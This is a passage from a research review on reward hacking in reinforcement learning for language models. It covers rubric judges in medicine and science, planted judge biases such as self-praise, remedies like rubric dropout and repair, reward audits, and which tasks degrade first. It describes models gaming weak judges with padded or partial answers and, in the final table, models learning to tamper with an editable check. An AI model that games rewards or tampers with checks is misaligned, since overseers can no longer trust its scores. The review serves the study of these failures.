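With the exact check alone, quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts where the model had newly learned to meet the constraints and by 1.26 points on prompts where it had already met them. The difficulty of meeting the constraints therefore does not fully explain the decline.

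For Qwen3-1.7B, the average answer shrank from 485 tokens to 152. Learned rewards in chat usually make answers longer, which suggests that the direction of the damage depends on the reward rather than on chat itself. The language model that judged quality was instructed to consider depth, so it may have penalized short answers too heavily. The five-numbers example shows that at least some of the decline in quality is real.

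A stronger KL penalty preserved quality mainly by preventing the model from learning. At the setting that kept Qwen3-1.7B's quality at its original level, constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22 to 23.00. Directly rewarding answers that were probable given the request made the model write long, repetitive text, and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

Yoon and colleagues found a similar pattern in publicly released models. In all three pairs of OLMo 3 checkpoints they compared, the version after reinforcement learning met more constraints than the DPO version before it but gave worse answers. The reinforcement learning also included other tasks, so the constraint reward may not be the only cause.

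The verifiability view is consistent with these results, because it is hard to check whether an answer serves the request even when the constraint is easy to check. The reward-error view explains them more directly, since the reward gives full credit to an answer that ignores the request. The damage also extended beyond the constraints used in training. On three benchmarks that grade answers against rubrics, training with the exact check alone improved on the starting models in only 14 of 45 comparisons, while CALIF did so in 40.

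## Medicine and science scored against rubrics

A program can count the words in a medical answer but can't check whether it warns about a dangerous drug, so developers often have a language model judge such answers against a rubric. Researchers can then experiment by changing the judge while keeping the prompts, the rubrics and the model being trained the same.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

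Each criterion has a weight, and the judge marks it as met or not met. The reward is

(total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria).

Some rubrics also list faults, such as inventing a reference, and an answer earns the weight of a fault by avoiding it.

In an invented example, someone with a stomach ulcer asks whether ibuprofen is safe. Answer A warns about bleeding and mentions paracetamol without a dose. Answer B gives the same warning and lists the symptoms that need urgent care.

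| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen can make an ulcer bleed | 5 | Met | Met |
| Suggests paracetamol and gives the maximum daily dose | 3 | Not met | Not met |
| Lists symptoms that need urgent care | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Correct reward | | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Reward if the judge credits A for paracetamol without a dose | | 0.8 | 0.7 |

One grading error reverses the ranking of the answers. The experiments below use a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt, so this error would train the model to name a drug without giving the dose.

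### A weak judge and a strong judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each domain, one run used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the answers against the same rubrics but did not influence training.

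The first three rows of the table compare each judge with the panel's majority on answers the model gave before training. The last row covers the training itself. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share, by weight, of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected.

| | Medicine, weak judge | Medicine, strong judge | Science, weak judge | Science, strong judge |
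|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel | 82.9% | 92.1% | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Credited against the panel's majority | 10.3% | 4.8% | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Refused against the panel's majority | 6.8% | 3.2% | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| New credits that the whole panel rejected | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The last row is a conservative estimate, because a criterion isn't counted if even one panel model accepts it. Repeating the medical run with the weak judge on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters gave almost the same result, starting near 39% and rising by about 25 points.

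A rising share of false credits doesn't by itself prove that the model is exploiting the judge more. As the model runs out of easy improvements, it might go from 60 genuine and 40 false credits in one interval to 20 genuine and 40 false in a later one. The false share then rises from 40% to 67%, although the number of false credits is the same. Evidence of actual damage has to come from the quality of the answers.

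In the medical run with the weak judge, the reward calculated from the panel's marks rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450. In science, it rose from 0.302 to 0.357, then fell to 0.353. The weak judge's reward continued to rise in both domains.

Scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, show a similar decline. Under the weak judge, the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as a loss of 25% of the gain, but the scores in their table give 19%. Under the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. Each setting had only one training run, so the peak may come at a different step in another run.

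Mahmoud and colleagues had language models describe and sort 53,447 cases from the four runs in which a judge wrongly gave credit. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, as in the paracetamol example. In 35%, it credited something that the answer only implied or left unsupported, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges and for both medicine and science.

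The model could have genuinely met many more criteria. With the rubric in its instructions, the untrained model received panel scores of 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science, higher than any trained version received without the rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues use this difference to detect when training has stopped helping. They sample answers from the model with the rubric in its instructions, then calculate how much less probable the same answers are, per token, when the model sees only the question. The gap narrows as the model learns to write such answers without the rubric. Within each run, this measure correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of the reward's peak. A developer could therefore stop training at about the right time without using a panel. The method depends on the rubric, so it can't detect whether the rubric is faulty.

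### Medicine compared with science

The weak judge agreed with the panel less often in science than in medicine, and science had the higher share of wrong credits throughout. But that share rose by only 12 percentage points in science, compared with 26 in medicine. Science had less room to rise because it started at 63%, but this explains only part of the difference, because the odds that a new credit was wrong also grew less in science, by a factor of 1.8 compared with 2.9 in medicine.

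Changing the judge affected the wrong-credit share more than changing the domain did, which is the most important result for the reward-error view. With the weak judge, the final shares in medicine and science differed by 10 points. Replacing it with the strong judge lowered the final share by at least 44 points in medicine and 47 in science. But a judge's accuracy before training predicted only how high the share was, not how fast it grew.

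The verifiability view can't explain the effect of the judge, since the tasks stayed the same. It also doesn't clearly predict which domain should suffer more, because many science questions have a definite answer but their rubrics also assess explanations. The view is consistent with a better judge delaying the damage, and even the strong judge gave credits that the whole panel rejected. Testing whether these tasks degrade before mathematics would require a comparable run with an exact check.

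A second comparison, in which science did much worse than medicine, supports the measurement view. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models on rubrics from the same collection, again with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 provided the reference score on separate benchmarks: the hardest part of HealthBench for medicine and ResearchQA for science. The table compares the best reference score with the average over steps 400 to 600.

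| Model size | Medicine, best | Medicine, late average | Science, best | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |

The late averages were 10% to 18% below the best score in medicine and 25% to 34% below it in science. But in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge, the panel's reward fell by about 5% in medicine and 1% in science. The fall on ResearchQA may have been larger because every science answer reached the length limit late in training, so some may have been cut off. The models and benchmarks also differed. Whether medicine or science degrades more therefore depends on the experiment, even when the same weak judge supplies the reward.

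The panel is also an imperfect reference. On answers marked by medical and science experts, its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that weights recognizing met and unmet criteria equally. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80, similar to the panel. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, was only slightly worse, scoring 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. But these answers came from older GPT-4 models that had not been trained against the weak judge, so they probably contained fewer of the mistakes that such training produces.

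### More complete but worse answers

A judge can mark every criterion correctly and still reward a bad answer if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this by comparing the medical model trained under the strong judge with the original model. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it.

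| Average rating without the rubric (1–7) | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline to what the rubrics reward. In their sample, about 90% of the rubric weight was for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers nearly tripled in length.

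Factual correctness may have fallen mainly because the trained model makes more claims. The extra errors could still harm a patient. The rating instructions tie the score to the number of false claims, so a longer answer can score lower even if the same proportion of its claims are false. For a given prompt, versions that met more inclusion criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims, but not a higher proportion of them.

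A better judge reduces this second kind of damage without removing it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the falls were 1.65 and 0.31. (These figures come from a separate comparison, so the medical result differs slightly from the table.)

The rise in HealthBench scores under the strong judge is also limited evidence of better answers, because HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics. When the panel judged answers to HealthBench prompts without the rubric, the majority still preferred the original model's answers in 57% of non-tied cases. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 points on these prompts. This smaller decline may be because HealthBench gives 22.5% of its weight to avoiding faults, but nobody has tested this by changing the weights and training again.

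An incomplete rubric is an error in the reward, so the result fits the reward-error view. It is also the best support for the verifiability view in these domains, because an expert can list the facts an answer should contain but not every way it might mislead, digress or bury the important point.

### Planted biases

Real judges have several biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one bias at a time. Their reward was

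ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × bonus,

where the bonus was 1 if a second judge found a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed layout. Qwen3-4B trained with each bonus on health questions from HealthBench and on an instruction-following dataset called VerInstruct.

The table shows when reward hacking began, defined as the first step at which the bonus clearly separated the two scores and the feature was common among high-scoring answers.

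| Rewarded feature | Onset on health questions | Onset on instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 91 | Step 116 |
| Phrases of blessing | Step 68 | None |
| Self-praise | Step 460 | Step 478 |
| Fixed layout | None | Step 301 |

The same error in the reward caused early hacking on one task and none on another. A model often adds good wishes when replying to a sick person, but rarely does so in an answer that must follow formatting instructions. This fits the reward-error view, according to which an error matters only if the model is likely to produce the answers that the error favors.

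Wang and colleagues found that hacking generally started sooner when the feature was associated with good answers. They measured this association over the first 60 steps, before any hacking, by checking whether answers with the feature were more or less likely to do the task well. The odds of finding self-praise in a good answer were about half those for a poor one, and hacking took more than 450 steps to start. The pattern is based on six runs and leaves out the two in which no hacking appeared.

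How early a model started hacking its reward didn't predict the amount of damage. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 and a model trained without any planted bias scored 47.4. Models trained to use particular words or phrases of blessing scored 44.4 and 43.2. The self-praising model, the last to start hacking, scored 36.1. Self-praise also did the most damage on instruction following. The first task to degrade may therefore not degrade the most.

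### Changing the rubric

One remedy, Yang and colleagues' Rubric Dropout, leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion earns a reward only some of the time. It leaves out the same part for all answers to a prompt so that their scores remain comparable.

A small calculation shows why this might work. Suppose two answers each score 10 weighted points above the average for their prompt, one because of a single criterion and the other by one point on each of ten criteria. If each criterion has an even chance of being left out, both answers lead by 5 points on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is 5 points for the first and only 1.6 for the second. Training therefore gets a much steadier signal from the answer that is better on many criteria. Yang and colleagues offer this reasoning as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

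Dropping half the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4 in science and from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine. The best scores during training hardly changed, so the benefit was a slower decline. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a worse result than dropping none. So did giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the current answers, perhaps because this concentrated training on the criteria that were easiest to exploit.

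The improvement in medicine may be noise. Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with the same dropout setting and got late averages of 23.1 and 26.2. That difference is larger than the gain in medicine at 8 billion parameters. The 7-point gain in science is more convincing, though it also comes from single runs.

Random omission can't supply a criterion that was missing from the start. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to find such gaps before training. One language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious flaw. For example, the answer might correctly name Paris as the capital of France but place it in Asia. A second model confirms the flaw, and a third revises the rubric so that the flawed answer loses reward. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

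On nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the unrepaired ones. On one benchmark the average number of criteria grew only from 4.36 to 4.66, so most of the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them. Models trained with the repaired rubrics also did better on general chat benchmarks, with and without adjustments for length and style. The evidence that repair prevents reward hacking is indirect because the study did not track a trusted score during training. The study also did not test medicine or science.

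### Auditing a reward before training

The reward-error view needs a measure of error that researchers can specify before they see the damage. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) proposes one and tests it on a task where a program can calculate the true reward. A model explains why an access-control rule allowed or blocked a request, citing some of the request's ten features. The program checks all 124,416 possible requests to determine which features were sufficient for the decision.

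The true reward combines recall, the share of the necessary features that the model cites, with precision, the share of cited features that matter. If three features determine a decision and the model cites them along with five others, recall is 1, precision is 0.375, and their harmonic mean, the main part of the reward, is 0.55. A flawed reward that checks only whether the cited features are sufficient would give this answer full marks.

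To audit a reward, Arunkumar and colleagues apply it to prepared explanations whose true scores are known. They measure its selection error, which is the chance that it scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. They also record whether the reward is optimistic, scoring explanations too high on average, or pessimistic. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which started with a true reward of 0.731. Where the last column gives two figures, they are from two runs.

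| Reward used in training | Selection error | Bias | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Cited features are sufficient | 0.208 | Optimistic | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | Optimistic | 0.692 |
| Decision is correct | 0.504 | Optimistic | 0.714 |
| Exact, with 15% random errors in reading citations | 0.143 | Pessimistic | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | Pessimistic | 0.865 |

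(The judge's audit used a different set of requests from the others.)

With the sufficiency and recall rewards, the model padded its explanations with irrelevant features. The reward for a correct decision gave nearly every answer full marks, so 137 of 150 training steps had no effect. Random errors weakened the useful signal without encouraging any particular trick. The language-model judge did no measurable harm.

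Predicting which of these will happen takes more than an audit of the reward. It also takes a short trial run to find out how often the answers to a prompt receive different scores. In the first set of experiments, the loss of true reward compared with exact training was roughly

loss = c × selection error × share of steps with a usable signal,

with c = 1.81 for optimistic rewards and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. With a selection error of 0.2 and a signal on 60% of steps, this gives a loss of 0.22 for an optimistic reward and 0.09 for a pessimistic one.

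Arunkumar and colleagues fitted this formula after the first set of runs had finished, so the later replications are the better test. The replications used different software, two model families and several training settings. The four kinds of outcome reappeared, and optimistic rewards again did more damage for the same selection error. The sufficiency reward caused a loss in all 10 replication runs, though only 7 of the losses exceeded two standard errors. The losses were smaller than in the first experiments, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096 compared with 0.218, and none of the explanations tested could account for the difference.

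On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini was optimistic in both domains. It wrongly credited more criteria than it wrongly refused, by 3.5 percentage points in medicine and 15.4 in science, and both runs showed reward hacking. GPT-OSS-120B was also slightly optimistic, by 1.6 and 3.1 points, but the panel found no growing exploitation. In this rough comparison, the direction of a judge's bias is not enough to predict reward hacking without the selection error, which Mahmoud and colleagues didn't measure.

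The only language-model judge in the experiments was pessimistic and did no damage, so the audit has not yet been tested on a harmful one. Arunkumar and colleagues got similar results when they applied the audit to 14 real access policies, but the task was so easy that training had little effect and they couldn't distinguish any damage from zero.

Applying the method to medicine would also require prepared answers with trustworthy scores. Experts could provide these, but they would have to anticipate the kinds of answers training might produce. If they scored the answers only against the existing rubric, the audit could find the judge's mistakes but would miss flaws the rubric doesn't cover.

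## Comparing when degradation starts across tasks

The conflicting results for medicine and science show that comparing tasks across separate studies is unreliable. To show which kinds of task degrade first, researchers would have to test several kinds repeatedly during a single training run, with a measure of quality for each. Nobody appears to have published such a test covering chat, fiction, opinion, mathematics and code together. The nearest studies either apply one method to several tasks or test several tasks at a few points in one model's training.

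### One method, three tasks

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning on three tasks, each with its own learned reward. The rewards for being a helpful chat assistant and for summarizing Reddit posts came from models fitted to preferences. The reward for the third task, writing factually accurate summaries of news articles, came from a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another.

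The assistant learned to write lists, which rose to about 50% of its answers with three of the five reward models tested and with the average of all five. The comparisons used to train the reward models showed no obvious preference for lists, which made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. The summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more from the posts, while the news summaries quickly became shorter and left out numbers, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

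Eisenstein and colleagues plotted these features against training steps, and their plots are the closest thing in the literature to curves showing when degradation starts on each task. The curves can't be used to rank the tasks, because the assistant was a small PaLM 2 model, the summarizers were older T5 models, and the rewards differed too. They also track only changes in style, so they don't show when readers would have begun to find the answers worse.

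Even for a single task, when degradation appears to start depends on the evaluator. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated the trained models with a larger reward model, trained on the same comparisons as the smaller ones, and with PaLM 2, which had not seen those comparisons. Evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more cases of answers getting worse as KL grew. Using only the larger reward model would have put the onset later or missed it.

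### Chat and mathematics in the same model

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained copies of one 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on chat, on mathematics, or on both. The chat prompts came from real conversations with ChatGPT. A reward model scored the chat answers, and an exact check scored the mathematics answers. All the runs in the table used online DPO, in which the model keeps writing new answers and learns from pairs of better and worse ones. GPT-4o judged the answers on the chat benchmark, Arena-Hard.

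| Training | MATH-500 | AMC23 (mathematics) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 23.7% | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7% | 32.9% | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0% | 15.0% | 50.4 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7% | 30.4% | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3% | 13.2% | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3% | 31.7% | 57.1 |

When Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model on chat alone, its MATH-500 accuracy fell by 12.4 points, about a quarter of its original value, while its chat score nearly doubled. They had picked the checkpoint with the highest length-adjusted reward on held-out chat prompts, so mathematics was already much worse by the time chat looked best, which is the reverse of the usual order.

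The result compares only two points in a run, so it doesn't show when math performance began to decline. Another limitation is that a language model judged the chat answers. The paper also gives conflicting AlpacaEval scores for what appear to be the same runs, so Arena-Hard is the safer measure of chat performance. Still, the 12-point fall on MATH-500 is far larger than the standard error of 1.6.

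Although training on chat alone harmed mathematics, training on mathematics alone slightly improved chat, perhaps because Arena-Hard includes some mathematics and coding prompts. Training on both kept nearly all the gain in mathematics, so the chat reward did little harm to mathematics when an exact check was also used. This supports a modest version of the verifiability view, in which a task is protected if developers actually check it during training.

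Length and variety didn't follow the usual pattern either. Answers grew longer in the chat runs, but in some mathematics runs they became so short that performance fell. Lanchantin and colleagues measured variety by the entropy of the model's next-word predictions, which is low when the model is nearly certain what to write next. By this measure, variety fell substantially in the mathematics runs with fresh answers, where the task had an exact check, and less in the chat runs.

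### Benchmarks at each stage

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for a 405-billion-parameter model after each training stage: supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with exact checks.

| Benchmark | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
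| HumanEval+ (code) | 93.3 | 93.9 | 92.9 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| PopQA (facts) | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, length-controlled) | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| Safety (average of six tests) | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

The largest fall during DPO was on MATH, where a program can check the answers. If the score covers all 5,000 test problems, the drop of 3.5 points is more than three standard errors. The score on GSM8K, where answers are equally easy to check, rose slightly, so verifiability doesn't explain the difference between the two. The last stage more than made up the loss on MATH, so comparing only the first and last checkpoints would show an improvement. The code score fell slightly during that stage, by fewer than two of HumanEval+'s 164 problems.

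A table like this can show which stage a loss occurred in, but not when it began within that stage. Chat quality could also have peaked halfway through DPO and then declined, while still ending far above its starting point.

Karouzos and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of variety across tasks, measuring 15 tasks at each stage of OLMo 3's training. In Think, the reasoning version, supervised fine-tuning alone removed 64% of the base model's variety on GSM8K, about as much as fiction had lost by the end of training. In the finished models, 16 answers to a GSM8K problem amounted to about 1.3 effectively distinct answers, half the figure for fiction. The steepest losses in Think were 79% on TruthfulQA, which has an answer key, and 78% on PRISM, which covers contested values.

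Some of this loss comes from the models making fewer mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement using only correct answers. 83% of the drop remained on IFEval, but only 38% remained on MBPP's programming tasks, so most of the loss on MBPP came from removing wrong programs.

Instruct, the version that answers directly, lost variety at different stages depending on the task. DPO removed the most variety from summarization and from questions about what a program does. On GSM8K, DPO slightly increased variety, and the last stage then reduced it by 37% of the base model's level. This may be because the exact checks in that stage rewarded the most reliable way of solving a problem.

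Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) isolate this effect more clearly in *MaD-RL*. They first taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to use each of five languages about equally often in its solutions, then trained it with a reward for correct answers only. The model came to write mostly in Chinese on GSM8K and mostly in Spanish on MATH. On code, with five programming languages to choose from, it largely went back to Python. The reward didn't directly favor any language, although the model may have been more accurate in some than in others.

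### Forgetting and reward hacking

A drop in mathematics performance after chat training could be due to reward hacking or forgetting. A better reward model would help with reward hacking but not necessarily with forgetting, which can occur even if the reward model never scores a mathematics answer.

Three tests can help distinguish them:

- Score the model's mathematics answers with the chat reward model before and after training. If that reward rises while accuracy falls, the model is probably hacking it. If both fall, forgetting is more likely.
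- Use the same reward model to choose among answers from the original model. A decline here can't be forgetting.
- Repeat the training without any mathematics prompts. If accuracy falls just as much, the loss is a side effect of training on other tasks.

*Nemotron-Cascade* reports what is effectively the third test. In early experiments, leaving mathematics prompts in the RLHF stage lowered the score on the AIME 2025 competition by 2%. The developers then excluded mathematics and competitive programming from that stage, since the reward model was likely to be less reliable there than an exact check. Because the prompts themselves made the difference, the reward was probably at fault. The drop is small, though, at less than one of the exam's 30 questions, so the score must be an average over repeated attempts.

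The decline in Lanchantin and colleagues' chat run looks more like forgetting, because they trained on general conversations rather than a set of mathematics problems. They didn't report how the reward model scored the mathematics answers, so reward hacking remains possible. The decline on Codeforces during DeepSeek's run with a helpfulness reward could also be due to either forgetting or reward hacking.

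InstructGPT's losses on standard benchmarks raise the same question. With OpenAI's remedy of mixing in ordinary text prediction, the training objective becomes, as Lambert sets it out:

maximize E[r(answer)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ · E[log π(ordinary text)].

γ sets the weight of the last term, which contains no information about errors in the reward. If adding this term restores a benchmark score, the drop was more likely caused by forgetting than by reward hacking, although the term may also reduce reward hacking by limiting how much the model changes.

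DPO-style training can cause similar losses. In 2024, Yu Meng and co-authors reported lower GSM8K scores after training with such methods, including their own variant, SimPO. The loss isn't inevitable, since Tülu 3 improved slightly on GSM8K after DPO.

The training method also affects how much a model forgets. In one 2025 experiment that Lambert describes, models learned to navigate city streets using compass directions, then took a test using left and right. The original model chose the correct step 80.8% of the time, compared with 91.8% after reinforcement learning and 1.3% after supervised fine-tuning. One explanation is that supervised fine-tuning pulls the model toward answers it might never have written, while reinforcement learning only changes the probabilities of answers it already writes.

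However, learning from its own answers didn't protect the Llama model in the chat run. Exact checks don't rule out forgetting either. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with exact checks improved weak skills but weakened some that models had already mastered. The losses were severe in Llama and Gemma models and milder in Qwen models. Part of the decline may be a statistical artifact, because a skill that scores unusually high on one test tends to score lower on the next even if nothing has changed. But that wouldn't easily explain why the model families differed.

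*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) suggests that the behaviors closest in meaning to the training task degrade first. In some of its models, truthfulness declined as soon as the model began to learn the task, so stopping training early could not prevent the decline. These models learned narrow tasks through fine-tuning, not preference optimization. If the same pattern holds for preference optimization, the order of degradation would depend on what the developers trained on, and no category of task would always degrade first.

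### Comparisons by behavior and by training method

Two 2026 studies do not provide the missing comparison, although their descriptions suggest that they do. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) fits curves like those of Gao and co-authors to nine behaviors. Only one, holding back unsolicited advice, rises and then falls sharply. Three improve steadily, and five decline mildly after a peak. The study compares models of increasing capability, which may differ in many other ways, so the curves do not show the order in which behaviors decline during training.

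*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) follows models from checkpoint to checkpoint, but compares training methods rather than kinds of task. Abahana counted a prompt as a case of reward hacking when the learned reward rose between checkpoints while a language-model judge's rating fell. This happened in 37 of 256 cases (14%) under the most aggressive form of reinforcement learning and in none under DPO.

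The 14% may be mostly noise. In 136 of the 256 cases, at least one of the two scores didn't change. Of the other 120, 37 showed reward hacking, both scores rose in 26, both fell in 27, and only the rating rose in 30. If the scores had moved at random, each group would contain about 30 cases, and differences at least this large would occur about half the time.

The experiment was also very small, with models about the size of GPT-2, 64 prompts and no repeated training runs. Abahana presents it as a demonstration of a method. In 3 of 12 settings, reward hacking appeared on individual prompts but not in the average scores. With a much larger set of prompts grouped by task, and several ratings of each answer, the method could show whether some categories begin to decline while the average is still improving.

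### When a decline becomes detectable

Onset depends on the test as well as the model. With two independent samples of n answers, the smallest difference that reaches the usual 5% significance level is about

1.96 · s · √(2/n),

where s is the standard deviation of the measure.

Suppose a researcher tests a model on the same 500 questions before and after training. If accuracy starts at 80%, the standard deviation s is 0.4, and the smallest drop the researcher can detect is about 5 points. If answers average 300 tokens with a standard deviation of 150, the smallest detectable rise is about 19 tokens. Both changes are about 6% of the starting value, but they aren't necessarily equally harmful. Five more wrong answers per hundred could be serious, but most readers wouldn't notice an extra sentence.

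This can make one change appear to start before another when it didn't. For example, both changes might begin at the first training step, with length growing by 3 tokens and accuracy falling by 0.2 points every 10 steps. The researcher would detect the change in length after about 60 steps and the change in accuracy after about 250. With 5,000 mathematics questions instead of 500, the fall in accuracy would be detectable after about 80 steps, so almost the whole gap came from the size of the test.

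A larger test removes this problem but doesn't provide a common unit of harm. Researchers could show people answers from before and after training and ask which they prefer. This would put chat and mathematics on the same scale if the judges could tell which mathematics answers were wrong, but it wouldn't detect the loss of variety in fiction.

### Evidence by category

Besides the size of the test, at least four differences between studies could produce an apparent order:

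- **Prompts.** Training on chat prompts puts pressure mainly on chat answers, and other tasks change only indirectly.
- **Rewards.** The two summarizers in *Helping or Herding?* changed length in opposite directions because one reward measured quality and the other factual support.
- **Starting ability.** A model that already solves 94% of GSM8K has little left to gain and much to lose, while a weak skill can improve enough to hide some damage.
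- **Evaluators.** An evaluator trained on the same data as the reward may detect a decline late.

For a fair comparison, researchers would train one model on a balanced mixture of tasks, with the same kind of learned reward for all of them. They would save frequent checkpoints, measure KL separately for each task, use evaluators trained on different data, and repeat the run.

Without such an experiment, the best available evidence on onset is measured in samples, training steps, stages or shares of a dataset, which can't be converted into one another. The table therefore groups its rows by task instead of ranking them. "Strength" refers to the strength of the evidence for the sign listed, which isn't always a sign of harm.

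| Category | Reward | Earliest reported sign | Measure | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Learned | Lists in about half of answers by the end of training, up from about 8% in the preference data (Eisenstein and colleagues) | Pattern matching | Strong for style, weak for harm |
| Summaries | Preference pairs, through DPO | Quality often peaks after a quarter of the data (Rafailov and colleagues) | GPT-4 win rate | Moderate; three methods and three model sizes |
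| Fiction | Example answers, then preference pairs | Less variety after supervised fine-tuning or DPO, depending on the data (Karouzos and colleagues) | Difference in meaning between samples | Moderate for the stage, none for the step |
| Opinions and personal decisions | Learned, with user ratings | More flattery after one update to GPT-4o (OpenAI) | User reports and expert impressions | Weak; no experiment isolated the cause |
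| Facts, when users object | Example answers, then preference pairs | More giving way after supervised fine-tuning or DPO, depending on the model (Blank and colleagues) | Correct answers abandoned | Moderate; two model families |
| Medicine | Rubric with a weak judge | Quality peaks at step 200 to 250 (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Stronger judges using rubrics | Moderate; single runs |
| Code | Learned, general-purpose | Accuracy falls within 32 samples (Frick and colleagues) | Unit tests | Strong for best-of-N, weak for training |
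| Mathematics | Learned, for correctness | Accuracy eventually falls with more samples (Cobbe and colleagues), but not by 128 with a newer reward model (Liu and colleagues) | Answer key | Moderate; best-of-N only |
| Mathematics | Learned, for chat | Accuracy down by a quarter at the best chat checkpoint (Lanchantin and colleagues) | Answer key | Moderate; one model, and the cause is unclear |
| Mathematics | Exact check | Less variety, with no fall in average accuracy over 10,400 steps in DeepSeek's run | Answer key and difference in meaning | Strong for accuracy in that run, moderate for variety |
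| Code-like puzzles | Exact check that the model can edit | Two of eight models learn to tamper within several hundred steps (Khalifa and colleagues) | Comparison with the original puzzle | Moderate; small models and one environment |
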